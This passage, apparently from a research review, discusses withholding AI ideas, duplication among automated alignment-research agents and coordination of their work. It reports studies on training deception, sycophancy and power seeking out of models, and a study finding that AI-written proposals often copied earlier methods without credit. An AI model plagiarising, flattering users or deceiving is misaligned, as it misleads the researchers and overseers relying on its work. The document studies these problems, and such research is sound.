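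Withholding an idea also harms safety work. It keeps people from using the idea to check models, leads some of them to spend time reinventing it, and prevents outsiders from pointing out its flaws. The case for withholding is therefore strongest for an idea that would make models much more capable, is hard to find and helps overseers little. Measuring whether a panel's judges make the same mistakes is nearly the opposite, since it helps overseers and adds little to any model's abilities.

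Chain of thought is the usual example in this debate because 19 months passed between the GPT-3 paper and Google's paper (see *Chain-of-thought reasoning*). The gap shows that a simple technique can take a long time to appear in a well-known paper, even when people are already using the model it works on. AI Dungeon players had already posted the trick publicly, so the gap doesn't show that anyone's silence caused the delay. The 19 months also include the time researchers needed to get access to a large model, run experiments and write them up.

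The gap also doesn't show that earlier publicity would have sped up AI, because few groups had a model large enough to benefit. Nye's scratchpad paper came out during those months. If the team hadn't heard about the players, this supports the view that others find an idea anyway. Researchers could provide better evidence by keeping a private, dated record of the ideas they withhold and later checking how long it took somebody else to publish each one.

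### Automated researchers and repeated ideas

AI agents can make parallel attempts very cheaply, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for ways to train ten measurable failures out of small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure, with about half an hour of training per attempt. The agents reduced all ten failures, and the best methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen.

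For seven of the failures, Chen's team also had ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Most of those attempts were similar to one another. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer some answers over others. The similarity didn't obviously hurt the results, since agents that explored a wider range of ideas did no better. Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that a judge model rated as novel. The winning methods under this rule scored at least as well on the main tests. In a separate audit of the trained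 models' behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Agents with the same blind spot may not notice it. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents could choose from 447 datasets for training a model. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same one as their largest source, and none ran a controlled comparison with an alternative. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents that had to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones produced four methods with different names but the same template, so counting the titles would have overestimated the number of ideas.

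Copies of a model don't always behave alike. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight runs with the same model and starting point ended with scores from 68.3 to 100, so someone who stopped after one run could have missed a much better solution. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave agents a question about immigration and support for social policy that 73 human teams had already analysed. Over 20 runs, OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a range of statistical methods as the people did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many models of the data. The question was fixed in advance, so the study provides little evidence about whether agents would choose different questions.

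Agents may also repeat what people have already published. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written proposals and papers. They then wrote to the researchers whose work was suspected of being copied. These researchers confirmed that seven documents copied an existing method step for step, and that five took most of their method from two or three earlier papers without credit. That is 24% of the total, or 36% if unconfirmed claims are included. The system that wrote most of the proposals had its own check for copying, but it removed only about 1% of proposals and missed documents that the experts rated as direct copies.

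Most of these proposals came from a 2024 model, and the experts didn't examine human proposals in the same way, so the study can't show that models copy more than people do. Its findings do make proposals like these poor evidence of independent invention. The system began by retrieving papers on its topic, and its model was trained on a vast amount of published text, so either source may well have included the earlier version.

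Duplicated alignment research can create false confidence, which is a greater danger than wasted computing. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could lead people to believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. In a forum post of the same name, they say that research agents share weights, training and data, so their errors are correlated. Ten studies that reach the same reassuring conclusion might then provide little more evidence than one. Human researchers share biases too, but they have not all learned from the same data.

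### Dividing up the work

A shared record of who is doing what should prevent some duplication. Chen's agents had a forum where they posted every result and its code. In a test on sycophancy, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% after the team removed it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be partly luck.

Sharing results can also make agents more alike. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two agents explored differently at first, then converged on the same component as they saw each other's scores on a leaderboard. Agents can also duplicate work that another agent has claimed. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that built the same feature from the same starting program and got the same score. They overlapped again on the next feature, even though one had posted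 a note claiming it. Zhang's team had more success with a separate agent that reviewed all the results and assigned each worker a different experiment. This coordinator used less than 0.6% of the tokens.

A laboratory can assign work to its own staff, but nobody can assign it to hobbyists and rival companies. To avoid duplication, they would have to register their plans voluntarily, and early enough for others to choose something else. That is hard to arrange. Members of the Protein Data Bank, for example, agreed to share their data only on publication, partly because competitors could easily copy a structure after somebody else had paid for the expensive work. The archive therefore records duplicated work well, but too late to prevent it.

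A coordinator also has to know which directions deserve several teams, and people don't agree on that. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked alignment researchers to rate AI-written research proposals. Before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident of a clear difference, and estimated that other experts would agree with 77% of those choices. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the others did no better than chance. Some of the models' mistakes came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt. If many laboratories used one such model to set their agendas, those agendas would all reflect that preference, and the laboratories' projects would become more alike.
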